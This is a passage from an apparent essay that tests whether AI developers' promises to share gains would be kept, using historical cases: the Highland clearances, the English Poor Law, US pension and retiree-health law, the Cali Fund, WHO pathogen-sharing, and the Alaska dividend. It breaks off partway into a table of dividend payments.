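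The comparison with AI is weakest on this need for labor, because enclosure took land from people whose work farmers still wanted. Most villagers went on working for wages, and some found extra work planting hedges and digging ditches. But the historian K. D. M. Snell calculated from poor relief records that, after a brief improvement, seasonal unemployment among men in the south, east and Midlands rose rapidly within ten years of an enclosure, and that women's prospects worsened too. Even so, a laborer without work in January could expect some at harvest, and others could move to the growing industrial towns. Vipra herself points out that AI seems to offer no equivalent of those towns' factory jobs. Enclosure shows how owners treated people with weak claims while still needing their labor, so it may be too hopeful a guide to how owners would treat people they did not need.

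AI developers' promises also concern gains that mostly do not exist yet. The commissioners at Cheshunt could ask how many cows a household had kept and compensate it for the pasture. A person who never receives a promised share of future AI profits has lost no existing income that could be measured in this way. Compensation could be based on lost wages for people whom AI displaces, but not for those who never had a job that it could take.

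## Two cases in which landowners stopped needing people: the Highlands and the Poor Law

The Scottish Highlands show more directly what happens to a customary claim when owners stop needing people. After 1746, landlords there lost their main use for the people on their estates. By 1800 they badly needed many of them again, and by 1830 they were trying to get rid of them. The tenants had hardly any legal protection throughout. English laborers are a useful comparison because they had a statutory claim to poor relief.

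### Land in return for soldiers

Before 1746 the British government had little control over the Highlands, and a clan chief's safety depended on how many armed men he could call out. MacDonnell of Keppoch said that his rent-roll consisted of five hundred fighting men. *The making of the crofting community, 1746-1930* (Hunter, 1974) describes how chiefs let most of their land at nominal rents to tacksmen, usually relatives who served as their officers. The tacksmen sublet it to the clansmen who filled the ranks. A chief who replaced the tacksmen and clansmen with a few efficient farmers would have collected more rent but lost his army.

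Under this arrangement, clan members expected their chief to provide them with land where their families had long lived. The Gaelic word *dùthchas* covers this expectation, which was a customary right that no court would enforce. The historian Tom Devine (1987) reports that later Highlanders widely believed in a "right to land", which he thinks may have come from the old exchange of land for service.

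In April 1746, at Culloden, the British army defeated the Jacobites, who wanted to restore the exiled Stuart kings. The government then disarmed the clans and ended the chiefs' power to judge their clansmen. Chiefs no longer needed soldiers, and they wanted money to live like other British aristocrats. "The number and weight of their Guineas only are put in the scale," a Highlander wrote of the chiefs in 1774. The first to suffer were the tacksmen, who leased land from the chiefs and sublet it to smaller tenants. Landlords offered the tacksmen's farms to the highest bidder, and many tacksmen left for America.

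Devine warns against overstating the importance of 1746. Landlords did not reorganize their estates on a large scale until about twenty years later, when towns and industries to the south were buying far more of what the Highlands produced. Some had begun to ignore the custom before Culloden. The Dukes of Argyll were already letting land by competitive bidding in the early eighteenth century, but they had a power base outside the Highlands and depended less on their clansmen than other chiefs did. Their example therefore fits the theory that chiefs kept the custom because they needed their clansmen.

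Sheep made the change much more drastic. James Loch, who managed the Sutherland family's estates, wrote that the demand for wool let Highland owners charge four times their old rents. By Devine's figures, Sutherland had about 15,000 sheep in 1811 and 130,000 in 1820. One shepherd usually looked after 600 sheep, so the larger number would have needed only about 220 shepherds. Between about 1810 and 1825, Sutherland's landlords moved an estimated 8,000 to 9,000 people to the coast.

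### Kelp makes tenants valuable again

On the west coast and in the islands, landlords now needed many people to make kelp, the alkaline ash of burned seaweed, which manufacturers used in soap and glass. According to Warde's *Kelp*, it sold for £2 a ton around 1750, £10 by 1800 and £20 in 1810, after war had cut off supplies of barilla, a Spanish substitute. Families cut the seaweed from the rocks, often standing in the sea, then dried it and burned it in stone kilns. By 1815 the industry employed 25,000 to 30,000 people.

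The fifth Duke of Argyll had been trying since 1771 to combine the small farms on his island of Tiree into larger ones. He reversed the policy in 1799 after learning that small tenants who made kelp could pay more rent than gentlemen farmers. He and other landlords divided the land into crofts, smallholdings with one tenant each.

The kelpers received little of the money. Hunter puts their pay at about £2 a ton even when kelp sold for £20, and the landlord's total costs, including shipping, at about £3 17s. That left the landlord more than £16 a ton. He could pay so little because he owned the shore, bought all the kelp and owned the land where the kelpers lived. Landlords deliberately made crofts too small to support a family and charged more rent than the land could yield, so tenants had to find other work to make up the difference. In Sutherland, where the landlords wanted fishermen, the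 agent Patrick Sellar described the plots as "pinched enough to cause them turn their attention to the fishing."

Tenants had one good outside option, emigration. In the spring of 1803, about two thirds of the tenants in two parishes on Lord MacDonald's Skye estate were preparing to leave for America, and he postponed his reorganization for a year. By one estimate, up to 20,000 Highlanders would leave that year. The Highland Society of Edinburgh, which landlords dominated, campaigned for a law to stop them, and in June Parliament passed the Passenger Vessels Act.

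The Act limited the number of passengers on a ship and required adequate food, water and medicine. Conditions on emigrant ships were often bad, so the rules had a humanitarian justification. But Charles Hope, the government lawyer who drew up the bill, admitted in an 1804 letter that it "was professedly calculated merely to regulate the equipment and victualling of Ships", and that he had also intended it to discourage emigration. The fare to Nova Scotia rose from about £4 to £10 or more. Hunter's figures for output and pay imply that a family earned roughly £3 or £4 a year from kelp, so one adult's passage now cost more than two years of this income.

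While landlords still needed the kelpers, they persuaded Parliament to make leaving more expensive. The kelpers' work was worth a great deal to their landlords, but they could not use that to bargain for better terms because they could not afford to leave. Any group that has valuable labor but no vote runs the risk that those who depend on its work will use the law to weaken its bargaining power.

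Landlords also promised land in these years to men who enlisted, as a way to raise regiments for the army. After 1800, families on several estates believed that they had earned secure possession. But most small tenants had no lease and held their land from year to year. To evict them, a landlord needed only a writ from the local sheriff court.

### The price falls

Peace brought back foreign competition, and chemists learned to make alkali from salt. The government cut the import duty on barilla in the early 1820s and abolished the salt tax in 1825. The average price of kelp at Liverpool fell from just over £9 a ton in 1823 to £3 13s 4d in 1828. By one calculation, an estate that made 600 tons of kelp a year earned an average annual profit of £2,535 between 1817 and 1826 but could expect £160 in 1828.

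Duncan Shaw managed the Clanranald estate on the islands of South Uist and Benbecula. In 1816 he limited the new crofts to Benbecula because he feared provoking people on South Uist to emigrate. In 1827 he proposed to ship at least 3,000 people to America, almost half the population of the two islands. The landlord could not afford their passage and the government refused to pay for it.

Shaw's revised plan sorted people by the value of their kelp. Tenants in Benbecula made the best kelp on the estate, and they could stay "while the kelp is at all worth manufacturing." So could about 600 people in the north of South Uist. In the middle of the island, where kelp no longer paid, Shaw wanted to evict about 930 people and let their land for sheep. The estate did not follow the plan exactly, but it cleared several townships there over the next few years.

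All these people had the same landlord, lack of legal protection and customary claim, so the plan is unusually direct evidence that the landlord's need for them decided who could stay. The comparison is imperfect because some of the land in the middle of the island lay next to existing sheep farms, whose tenants would pay well for it. Devine reports a similar contrast on a larger scale. In the southern and eastern Highlands, landlords also evicted small tenants, but the new farms there grew crops and needed laborers, so many of the evicted found work nearby.

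Landlords now changed their minds about emigration. In 1827 Parliament removed the restrictions of 1803, and Highland landlords welcomed the change. One of them, Stewart Mackenzie of Seaforth, had written in 1819 of "the introduction of mutton in lieu of man" and calculated that he could spare 5,000 people. From about 1840, landlords evicted people to remove them from the Highlands altogether, often offering passage to Canada or Australia as the only alternative to destitution. During the potato famine of 1846–56, landlords and charities paid for an estimated 16,000 people to emigrate.

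Some landlords could not afford to keep their tenants, whatever they felt about them. Clanranald, Seaforth and several others had to sell land. Devine adds that landlords feared the cost of feeding so many people in a famine and saw no alternative to sheep. The historian Eric Richards, quoted in *Cruelty, Grievance, Denial* (Dublin Review of Books, 2007), calls the clearances one of many attempted "solutions" to the problem of maintaining a population on poor land. But landlords had helped to create that problem. The population of South Uist more than tripled between the mid-eighteenth century and 1831, largely because crofts and kelp wages let people marry early, and landlords had encouraged them to stay. Other owners evicted tenants they could afford to keep. John Gordon of Cluny, who was rich enough to buy Barra in 1841, shipped most of its people to Canada ten years later.

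A few landlords behaved better. Hunter is generally scathing about landlords' claims to paternal feeling but makes an exception for MacLeod of Dunvegan's conduct during the famine. However, MacLeod's tenants had no way to make his successors act as he had.

### How crofters won security in 1886

By the 1880s crofters were much better organized, though no more useful to their landlords. According to Devine, lasting and effective protest was fairly rare before 1860. In the early 1880s crofters in Skye began refusing to pay rent, and the Highland Land League campaigned for reform. In 1883 the prime minister, William Gladstone, appointed a commission of inquiry under Lord Napier. A year later Parliament gave the vote to most male householders in the countryside, including many crofters. The new Crofters' Party won five seats at the next general election.

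The *Crofters Holdings (Scotland) Act 1886* then barred landlords from removing a crofter unless the crofter had broken a listed condition, such as paying the rent on time. Either side could have a new Crofters Commission set a fair rent, which stayed fixed for seven years unless both agreed to change it. The Commission could also halt an eviction for unpaid rent while it considered an application. The Scottish Government's *Small landholdings in Scotland* also lists the rights under the Act to pass on a croft to an heir and to receive compensation for improvements.

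This was close to the promise of dùthchas, but now an authority could enforce it. The right was also definite, since each crofter could point to a particular holding. In the early 1970s Hunter counted some 10,000 crofters in the north-west Highlands and islands, almost ninety years after the Act and about 150 years after kelp stopped being profitable.

Votes were probably only part of the explanation. Gladstone appointed the Napier Commission before most crofters could vote, and five members of Parliament could not pass a law alone. Hebridean Connections' *Crofters Holdings (Scotland) Act, 1886* traces much of the Act to the Irish Land Acts of 1870 and 1881, so Parliament had already accepted similar measures for Ireland. Devine gives some of the credit to the public outside the Highlands, who had read about the later evictions and become less tolerant of landlords' power.

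The Act also took fairly little from landlords, who lost the power to evict at will and to set rents but continued to collect rent. It gave nothing to people without crofts or to families whom earlier landlords had evicted. Hunter argues that further unrest was inevitable because the Act provided no new land. Landless families went on raiding sheep farms into the 1920s, and by 1930 the government had resettled enough land to reverse much of the clearance in the north-west.

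### Poor relief as a way to keep harvest workers

English laborers had a stronger claim. Under Acts of 1597–98 and 1601, every parish had to support people with "no means to maintain them" and raise the money through the poor rate, a compulsory tax on property. Clark and Page (2000) call this "a legal right to subsistence" and estimate that roughly one person in ten was on relief in the early 1800s.

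The people who paid for relief also decided how generous it would be. *Agricultural Labourers and the Old Poor Law in Worcestershire 1790-1829* describes the usual rural parish as controlled by the squire, the clergyman and the principal farmers. From 1818, a large property holder could have up to six votes in parish meetings. Spending on relief more than tripled between 1783–85 and 1813, although such people might have been expected to keep it low.

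The economic historian George Boyer attributes much of this to farmers' need for labor, which in grain-growing areas was high at harvest and low in winter. A farmer who offered his workers nothing in winter might find that they had left by August. He could keep them by employing them all year or by paying harvest wages high enough to last until spring. In an article for Econlib, Boyer writes that it was cheaper to dismiss them in the autumn and let the parish support them.

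Suppose a laborer's family needs 10 shillings a week and the farmer has no work for him for 12 weeks. Keeping him on costs the farmer £6. If he goes to the parish instead, the £6 comes from the poor rate. If farmers who hire labor pay 60% of that rate, their share is £3 12s between them. Shopkeepers, craftsmen and farmers who work their own land pay the other £2 8s, although they get nothing from his labor at harvest.

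Boyer (1986), in *The Old Poor Law and the Agricultural Labor Market in Southern England*, tested this account by using three linked equations to explain differences among parishes in relief spending per person, laborers' yearly wages and unemployment. Spending was related to the crops a parish grew, the political power of farmers who hired labor, the distance from London and the work available in cottage industries such as lace making. Farmers' power is the most informative of these factors because there is no obvious reason it would matter if relief depended only on poverty. Distance from London also matters because laborers who could easily reach the city had a better outside option.

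Poverty also mattered. Real wages in fifteen southern grain counties fell by about 19% between 1767–70 and 1795, while spinning work for women disappeared. In 1831 parishes in Sussex spent 19s 4d per person on relief, compared with 4s 5d in industrial Lancashire, where there were more jobs. Steven King (not the Peter King who studied gleaning) attributes such gaps to regional differences in attitudes toward welfare, among both officials and the poor. Boyer claims only that some of the spending subsidized farmers, and his evidence for that is good.

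For much of the winter, farmers did not need these laborers, and the parish paid them anyway. But the farmers would need them again in August, so their willingness to support the laborers in January is weak evidence of how they would have treated workers they never expected to need again.

### The cut of 1834

In 1830 and 1831 laborers across southern England rioted and broke threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. Hammond and Hammond treat the rising as a demand for better conditions. The government's response included a royal commission on the Poor Laws, whose 1834 report recommended that able-bodied people and their families receive relief only in workhouses, where conditions would be worse than those of the poorest independent laborer. The commissioners complained that relief let farmers "dismiss and resume their labourers according to their daily or even hourly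 want".

Parliament adopted many of the recommendations that year in the Poor Law Amendment Act. The Reform Act of 1832 had given the vote to more middle-class men, but not to farm laborers. Boyer's figures for England and Wales show spending before and after:

| Year | Relief spending (£ million) | Real spending per person (1803 = 100) | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1776 | 1.5 | 64 | 1.6% |
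| 1803 | 4.3 | 100 | 2.2% |
| 1821 | 7.0 | 114 | 2.7% |
| 1831 | 6.8 | 108 | 2.0% |
| 1841 | 4.8 | 62 | 1.1% |
| 1851 | 5.0 | 68 | 1.1% |

Real spending on poor relief per person fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841. Boyer attributes this largely to changes in administration, not to a fall in poverty. One change was that farmers who hired labor lost some of their power over relief, so people with less need of the laborers had more say in how much relief laborers received. This did not happen everywhere, and many local authorities kept helping able-bodied men at home because keeping them in a workhouse cost more.

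The reform has other possible explanations. Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the time, had argued for years that relief discouraged work and saving and so created poverty. Landowners had a financial motive, since the commissioners claimed that relief had cut rents by half or more in many parishes. Taxpayers were also alarmed at the size of the bill. Any of these could have led to a cut even if farmers had needed as many laborers as before.

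### Custom, statute and the vote

English laborers lost less than the Highlanders did. A landlord could end dùthchas on his own estate with a writ, but ending poor relief required an Act of Parliament. Malthus and Ricardo both wanted to abolish relief gradually, but Parliament did not go that far. Relief fell from its old level, but the statute kept it in existence. In 1841 real spending per person was still about a third higher than in 1748–50, and the Poor Law remained in force until 1948.

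After the laborers' riots in England, the government appointed a commission that recommended cutting their relief, while the crofters' protests and rent strikes in Scotland led to a commission and then to secure tenure. An obvious explanation is the vote, which many crofters had by 1886 and the laborers of 1834 did not. That would fit the theory that people with a temporary power to cause trouble should use it to get the vote. But the crofters were also few, and what they wanted cost taxpayers little, whereas relief had cost 2% of national income. Opinion about landlords and the poor had also changed in the intervening fifty years.

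In England, too, a wider franchise did not always protect the poor. Many working men in the towns gained the vote in 1867, yet in the 1870s local authorities sharply restricted relief outside the workhouse. The number of people receiving it fell by a third between 1871 and 1876, without any new regulations. One reason may be that a man who accepted poor relief normally lost his vote, so the people with most at stake had no say.

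We cannot tell how much each difference between the two cases mattered, because there are only two cases and they differ in so many ways. They are also not independent, since the same Parliament legislated for both countries. Historians may have paid more attention to landlords who evicted thousands of people than to any who kept tenants they did not need.

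## Modern promises to people whose contribution has already been made

The Highland families who sent sons into a landlord's regiment in return for land had done their part before the landlord had to do his. A retired worker is in the same position, because her employer already has thirty years of her labor and cannot lose it by stopping her benefits. In the repeated game, $v$ is close to zero for her, although the company may still worry about younger workers who can see how it treats her.

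American employers commonly promised workers a pension and health coverage in retirement, and often the same company promised both to the same person. Federal law protects a pension that a worker has earned but leaves her retiree health coverage largely to the employer. Comparing the two gives a fairly good idea of how much a legal claim strengthens a promise once the party that made it has what it wanted.

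### What Studebaker's workers lost

In December 1963 the carmaker Studebaker announced that it would close its factory in South Bend, Indiana. Its pension fund did not hold enough money to pay everyone's pension. According to the legal historian James Wooten, about 3,600 people who had retired or were old enough to retire received full pensions. About 4,000 workers aged 40 to 59, who had 23 years of service on average, received roughly 15% of what their pensions were worth. Another 2,900 received nothing. The plan limited the workers' claims to the money in the fund, so they could not make the company pay the rest.

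Congress did not respond until 1974, when it passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA). The act limits how long an employer can make a worker wait before her pension vests, after which she keeps her right to it even if she quits or the company dismisses her. Employers must pay into a separate trust to cover the pensions workers earn, and cannot amend a plan to reduce what a worker has already earned. If a plan fails anyway, a federal insurer that collects premiums from employers pays the pensions up to a limit.

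Suppose a pension plan pays 1.5% of final salary for each year of service. A worker with 20 years of service and a salary of $50,000 has accrued a pension of $15,000 a year. Her employer can freeze the plan so that her remaining years add nothing, but it cannot reduce the $15,000.

Bankruptcy can still reduce a pension that workers have already earned. United Airlines handed its pension plans to the federal insurer in 2005, when they were about $9.8 billion short. The insurance covered about $6.6 billion of that, and workers and retirees lost the rest.

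### A promise of health coverage depends on its wording

ERISA exempts health plans from its vesting and funding rules, so an employer can change or end its retirees' health coverage unless it has bound itself not to. Judges have explained the exemption by the difficulty of predicting medical costs. An actuary can estimate decades ahead what a pension formula will cost, but when ERISA passed in 1974, nobody could say what treating a retiree would cost in 2000.

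General Motors gave its salaried employees booklets saying that it would pay for their health coverage for life. In most of the booklets, GM also reserved the right to change or end the plan. When it made retirees pay part of the cost from 1988, they sued, and in 1998 a federal appeals court ruled for the company in *Sprague v. General Motors*. The court reasoned that a promise of lifetime coverage was not a guarantee if the company had reserved the right to change it.

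Union members had contracts, which bind employers more firmly than booklets do but usually last only a few years. In 2000 M&G Polymers bought a chemical plant in West Virginia and signed an agreement to give certain retirees "a full Company contribution" toward their health coverage. In 2006, after the agreement had expired, the company announced that these retirees would have to pay part of the cost.

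The regional appeals court had favored retirees in such disputes since the 1983 case *Yard-Man*. Its reasoning resembled the theory of the commitment problem. A company has no legal duty to bargain with a union over the benefits of people who have already retired, so a union was unlikely to leave those benefits to later negotiations. The court therefore inferred that a promise to retirees probably lasted as long as they were retired.

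In *M&G Polymers v. Tackett* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the inference that retiree benefits last for life when a union agreement doesn't say how long they last. Judges must read such an agreement as they would any other contract. Four justices added that retirees don't need explicit words to win, because other terms or evidence may show what the two sides intended.

*CNH Industrial v. Reese* (2018) eliminated most of what remained of *Yard-Man*. CNH, which makes farm and construction equipment, had promised retirees health benefits in a 1998 agreement that expired in 2004. The appeals court called the agreement ambiguous, partly because it tied health coverage to pension eligibility, and then relied on outside evidence that favored the retirees. The Supreme Court reversed without hearing oral argument. It held that the health benefits ended with the agreement, which had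 an end date and made no exception for them.

The Court's position is defensible because the unions had bargaining power when they signed and could have insisted on the word "lifetime". But the rulings put the whole risk of vague wording on the people who could no longer negotiate. Even if a court treated an AI developer's pledge as a contract, a pledge that gave no duration would have the same problem.

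### How many employers still offer coverage

In 1988, 66% of American firms that had 200 or more workers and offered them health benefits also offered health benefits to retirees, according to an insurance industry survey. The share was 29% in 2020, 27% in 2021, and 21% in both 2022 and 2023, according to *Section 11* (2023), part of an annual survey by KFF, a health policy research organization. KFF reports 24% for 2024, which it considers similar to the year before.

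These percentages count firms, so they don't show how many retirees lost promised coverage. Some of the fall must come from newer companies that never offered any. Other employers excluded only future hires, which breaks no promise to people who have already retired. *The surprising impact of offering retiree medical benefits* (2025), by the benefits consultancy Mercer, reports that by 2023 only 17% of employers with at least 500 workers offered new hires retiree coverage for the years before Medicare, the public insurance that normally starts at 65, and 13% offered it for the years after 65. The GM, M&G and CNH cases are better evidence of broken promises, because those companies cut or tried to cut benefits that people were already receiving.

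### Rising costs, new accounting and closed pensions

The law may not be the main reason for the difference, since health coverage became much more expensive. If a retiree's coverage cost $3,000 in 1990 and the price rose by 7% a year, it would cost about $11,600 by 2010. A private pension of $3,000 would usually still cost $3,000, because few private pensions rise with inflation. Employers therefore had a stronger motive to cut health coverage than pensions. But pensions also became a heavy burden after share prices and interest rates fell in the early 2000s, and solvent employers still had to pay what workers had earned.

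From 1993, companies also had to report the cost of retirees' health coverage while workers were earning it, instead of when the bills arrived. GM alone recorded a charge of about $21 billion. According to Mercer, companies began closing plans to new hires after this change. The coverage cost no more than before, but investors could now see the cost. Similar accounting rules for pensions in the 1980s had given companies a reason to stop offering those too, but did not let them reduce the pensions workers had already earned.

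The share of private-sector workers in traditional pension plans fell from 38% in 1980 to 20% in 2008, as many employers stopped offering them. ERISA did little to keep employers offering pensions, and its cost and paperwork may even have encouraged them to stop. It did protect the benefits that workers had earned before their employer changed its mind. People who had not yet started work had earned no benefits, so they had no claim to enforce under the act.

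Retired coal miners won more protection for their health coverage than most retirees did. In 1988 the Pittston company stopped paying for the health care of about 1,500 retirees, widows and disabled miners. Its working miners went on strike the next year and stayed out for about ten months. In 1992 Congress passed a law that made coal companies pay for the health care of many retired union members. The retirees had no labor to withhold, so they needed the help of working miners, which they would not have had if the mines had been automated.

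### Genetic data and the Cali Fund

Unlike retirees, who worked for the company they expect to pay them, countries that supply genetic data may never deal with the companies that use it. If a company wants to collect a plant from a country's rainforest, the country can refuse or ask for a share of any profits. But once a researcher has published the plant's genetic sequence in an open database, any company can download it, and the country cannot take it back. Makowska-Curran notes in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action* that companies have profited from this data without any obligation to share the returns.

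Almost every government agreed in 2024 to set up the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), large companies that benefit from genetic sequence data "should contribute" 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, as "an indicative rate". The sectors it lists range from medicines and cosmetics to services that analyze the data, including AI. At least half the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities, where appropriate.

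Dwyer (2025), in *Revealed*, reports that earlier drafts contained the stronger words "will" and "shall". Many African and Latin American countries wanted a binding rule and did not get one. The decision only invites governments to encourage companies to pay.

An analysis requested by the convention estimated that the fund could receive $1 billion to $10 billion a year. By the end of 2025 it had received $1,000, all from one company, TierraViva AI, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). In October 2026 The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reported that three companies had paid a total of $7,085 and two others had pledged $3,571. The payments over those twenty months equal about $7 for every $1 million of the low estimate for a single year.

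The largest companies could afford far more. Dwyer calculates that at the suggested rates AstraZeneca might owe $54–88 million a year and GSK $41–46 million. British officials invited both to be among the first to pay. AstraZeneca said it was still working out its position, and GSK said it was waiting for details. Siva Thambisetty, a law professor who follows the fund, thought the first company to contribute would win valuable goodwill. That goodwill is part of $R$ in the repeated game, and the big companies evidently did not think it was worth tens of millions of dollars.

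The drug industry has some reasonable complaints. Its international federation says the fund overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use the data. Companies also fear paying twice, because a country might not accept the fund's certificate as proof that they have already shared their gains. Juliette Landry of the think tank IDDRI told The Straits Times that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not.

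A compulsory payment would address the worry about competitors, at least among companies under the same rule. A consultancy's report for the British government found that a levy on profits would do less harm to competition and innovation than a flat fee or a subscription. Yet the British drug industry's trade association told the government that it "cannot over-emphasise the importance" of keeping payment voluntary. Its members may sincerely object to the fund's design, but they also save money by not paying while they object.

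The Cali Fund is not a clear case of a broken promise, because governments said what companies should pay and most of the companies had promised nothing. An AI developer that has made its own pledge might feel more bound by it, as the students in Vanberg's experiment did. The fund is also young, and Landry thinks it is too early to call it a failure.

Governments met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The conference president's draft decision, again titled *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps the suggested rates and would have a working group report to the next conference, in 2028. The fund could start paying out before then if it reaches $150 million, which would take about 35,000 years at the pace so far. According to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), developed countries also failed to meet their own voluntary promise to provide $20 billion a year for nature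 by 2025.

### Why influenza was different

Indonesia could withhold virus samples that vaccine makers needed, because influenza viruses change quickly and vaccines have to keep up. By early 2007 it was losing more people to H5N1 bird flu than any other country, and it had been sending samples to laboratories linked to the World Health Organization (WHO). Then it learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. In a pandemic Indonesia would probably have had to wait behind richer buyers for such a vaccine, so it stopped sending samples.

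WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, after four years of negotiation. A manufacturer that wants samples from WHO's laboratory network must now sign a contract with WHO. Makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs choose at least two commitments from a list. They can, for example, donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, or reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the network are also expected to contribute a total of $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run when the framework began.

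| | Cali Fund | Influenza framework |
|---|---|---|
| What companies are asked to give | 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue | Vaccines, drugs or other help by contract, plus shares of $28 million a year |
| What a company loses by refusing | Some goodwill and a certificate | Access to the network's virus samples |
| What companies have given | $7,085 in the first 20 months | More than $200 million in the first ten years or so |

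Contracts explain only part of this money. The annual payments are a term of the framework itself, which is not a treaty, yet most companies have paid them. The companies use the network every year and would be worse off if it stopped working, so self-interest may have mattered more than any threat of a lawsuit. The vaccine commitments, which are contractual, are harder to judge because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. When the next one comes, a government might stop a factory on its territory from exporting doses, whatever the manufacturer had signed.

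### The unfinished WHO talks

WHO's members are trying to extend this kind of exchange to other dangerous pathogens. The Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025, aims to give WHO rapid access to 20% of participating manufacturers' vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic, at least half of it as donations. But the members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex. They missed the May 2026 deadline and gave themselves another year.

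The two main proposals, one from the African countries and the other from the European Union, both include binding contracts (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). They differ over who should hold the samples and sequence data, on what conditions others may use them, and when a company's duty to share begins. Governments also disagree about whether to write complete standard contracts into the annex or to set minimum terms and let WHO negotiate with each manufacturer. Under the second option, WHO would settle much of the bargain later, perhaps when it urgently needed the manufacturer's vaccine.

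*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the September round ended without consensus and that governments were still discussing whether to exclude influenza viruses. On November 13 they repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026).

Withholding samples may not work as well for the next pathogen. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, points out that manufacturers can often get a pathogen or its sequence from another source, and that proving which sample led to a product may be impractical. He proposes that governments require sharing when they authorize or buy the product. A regulator can refuse to approve a vaccine no matter where the virus came from. Countries without an AI company could in principle similarly make a share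 of the gains a condition of selling AI services to their citizens, though a country with few paying customers would have little leverage.

### Other differences between the cases

The pension comparison is the stronger of the two because the employers were often the same and the retirees had already done the work in both cases. But Congress chose to protect the benefit with predictable costs, and employers might have been more willing to keep paying that one even without legal protection.

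St. Clare's Hospital in Schenectady, New York, is an example of what can happen to pensions without ERISA. The hospital was affiliated with the Catholic Church, and its pension plan used an exemption for church plans, so ERISA's rules on funding and insurance did not apply. In 2018, ten years after the hospital closed, more than 1,100 former employees learned that the plan was running out of money. About 650 of them lost their entire pensions. A predictable formula did not protect them, although the cause was a failure to set money aside rather than a refusal to pay by a company that could afford to.

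The two genetic cases differ in too many ways to show whether the contracts or the threat to withhold samples mattered more. Relatively few companies make influenza vaccines, while Makowska-Curran's study of the Cali Fund uses data for 21,690 firms, any of which can hope that the others will pay. Rich countries also fear a pandemic more than the loss of a distant forest, so they had their own reasons to want a working system. Indonesia's refusal would have achieved much less if nobody else had needed the virus.

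The contracts were partly a result of that refusal. The countries that asked for a binding rule in 2024 had far less to withhold, because so much of their genetic data was already public. They could still restrict new collecting, but that would not affect a company working from sequences it had already downloaded.

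## States that live on oil: the Alaska dividend and the wider record

A state that owns oil can make companies pay for it, unlike the countries waiting for money from the Cali Fund, which cannot charge for data they have already published. But once the royalties arrive, the government needs less from its residents because it can pay for schools and police without taxing their wages. A government living on AI revenue might be in the same position. Alaska went further than most oil states and gave residents a yearly cash share under a formula written into law. It followed the formula for more than thirty years, but since 2016 it has usually paid about half the formula amount or less.

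### How the fund and the dividend work

Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976, a year before the pipeline from the Prudhoe Bay oil field opened. The amendment puts at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties, lease payments and similar income into the Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal only in assets that produce income, and would need another amendment to spend it. The legislature can also add money, and the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* describes yearly transfers meant to protect the principal from inflation.

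Investment income goes into a separate earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend. On June 30, 2026, the whole fund was worth $91.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation. About $73.8 billion was principal, including gains on investments not yet sold, and $18.1 billion was in the reserve.

The dividend comes out of the income. The legislature's first plan, in 1980, would have paid long-standing residents more than newcomers, but the US Supreme Court struck it down. Since 1982 everyone who qualifies has received the same amount, children included. The statutory formula is

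$$\text{dividend} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.21 \times \text{net income over five years} - \text{adjustments}}{\text{number of recipients}}$$

The fund's net income over the five years used for the 2016 dividend was about $13.1 billion. Keithley calculates in *Brad Keithley's Chart of the Week* that 21% of that was $2.758 billion, and that half of that amount, $1.379 billion, should have gone to dividends. After adjustments, each of about 638,000 recipients would have received $2,052, the figure Alaska Watchman (2026) gives.

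### The 2016 veto and the lawsuit

Oil prices fell by more than half between the middle of 2014 and early 2015. One of Alaska's main reserves shrank from $5.2 billion in fiscal 2012 to $0.3 billion in fiscal 2015 (Sanders, 2026, *Overview of the FY2027 Budget*). In May 2016 the legislature still approved the full transfer for dividends, which it estimated at $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut it to $695.65 million. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote but never held one, and each recipient got $1,022. Walker called the cut the hardest decision he had made as governor and said it was necessary to ensure future dividends (Associated Press, 2017).

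State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that because the statute said the fund's managers "shall" transfer the money, the transfer was automatic and a governor had nothing to veto.

The obstacle was a constitutional clause that forbids the state to dedicate revenue to a particular purpose in advance. Its drafters had wanted each year's legislature and governor to weigh every program against the others. The 1976 amendment exempted the Permanent Fund, and its last sentence sends the fund's income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". Wielechowski read those words as permission to commit the income to dividends by statute.

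The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Winfree's opinion in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) holds that the exception covers only money going into the fund, not money coming out. The last sentence lets the legislature keep the income in a separate account but not promise it to anyone in advance. The court found almost no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 meant to grant that power. It also noted that the legislature had approved the dividend transfer every year since 1982, apparently to avoid this problem. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

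Alaska's statute named the beneficiaries and said how to calculate the dividend, but Alaskans could not make the state pay that amount, even though the formula had not been repealed. A statute normally gives people a stronger claim than a company's policy does, but this one guaranteed only what the legislature and governor approved each year.

### What Alaskans have received since

Keithley, who campaigns for full dividends, says no official source regularly publishes the formula amount. Alaska Dispatch News (2017) calculated the 2017 figure below, and Keithley projected the 2024 figure. The last two are the amounts Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed, as reported by KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) and the Juneau Independent. Dunleavy says his proposals follow the statute. The payments up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend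 Applications & Payments*.

| Year | Formula amount | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2,052 | $1,022 | 50% |
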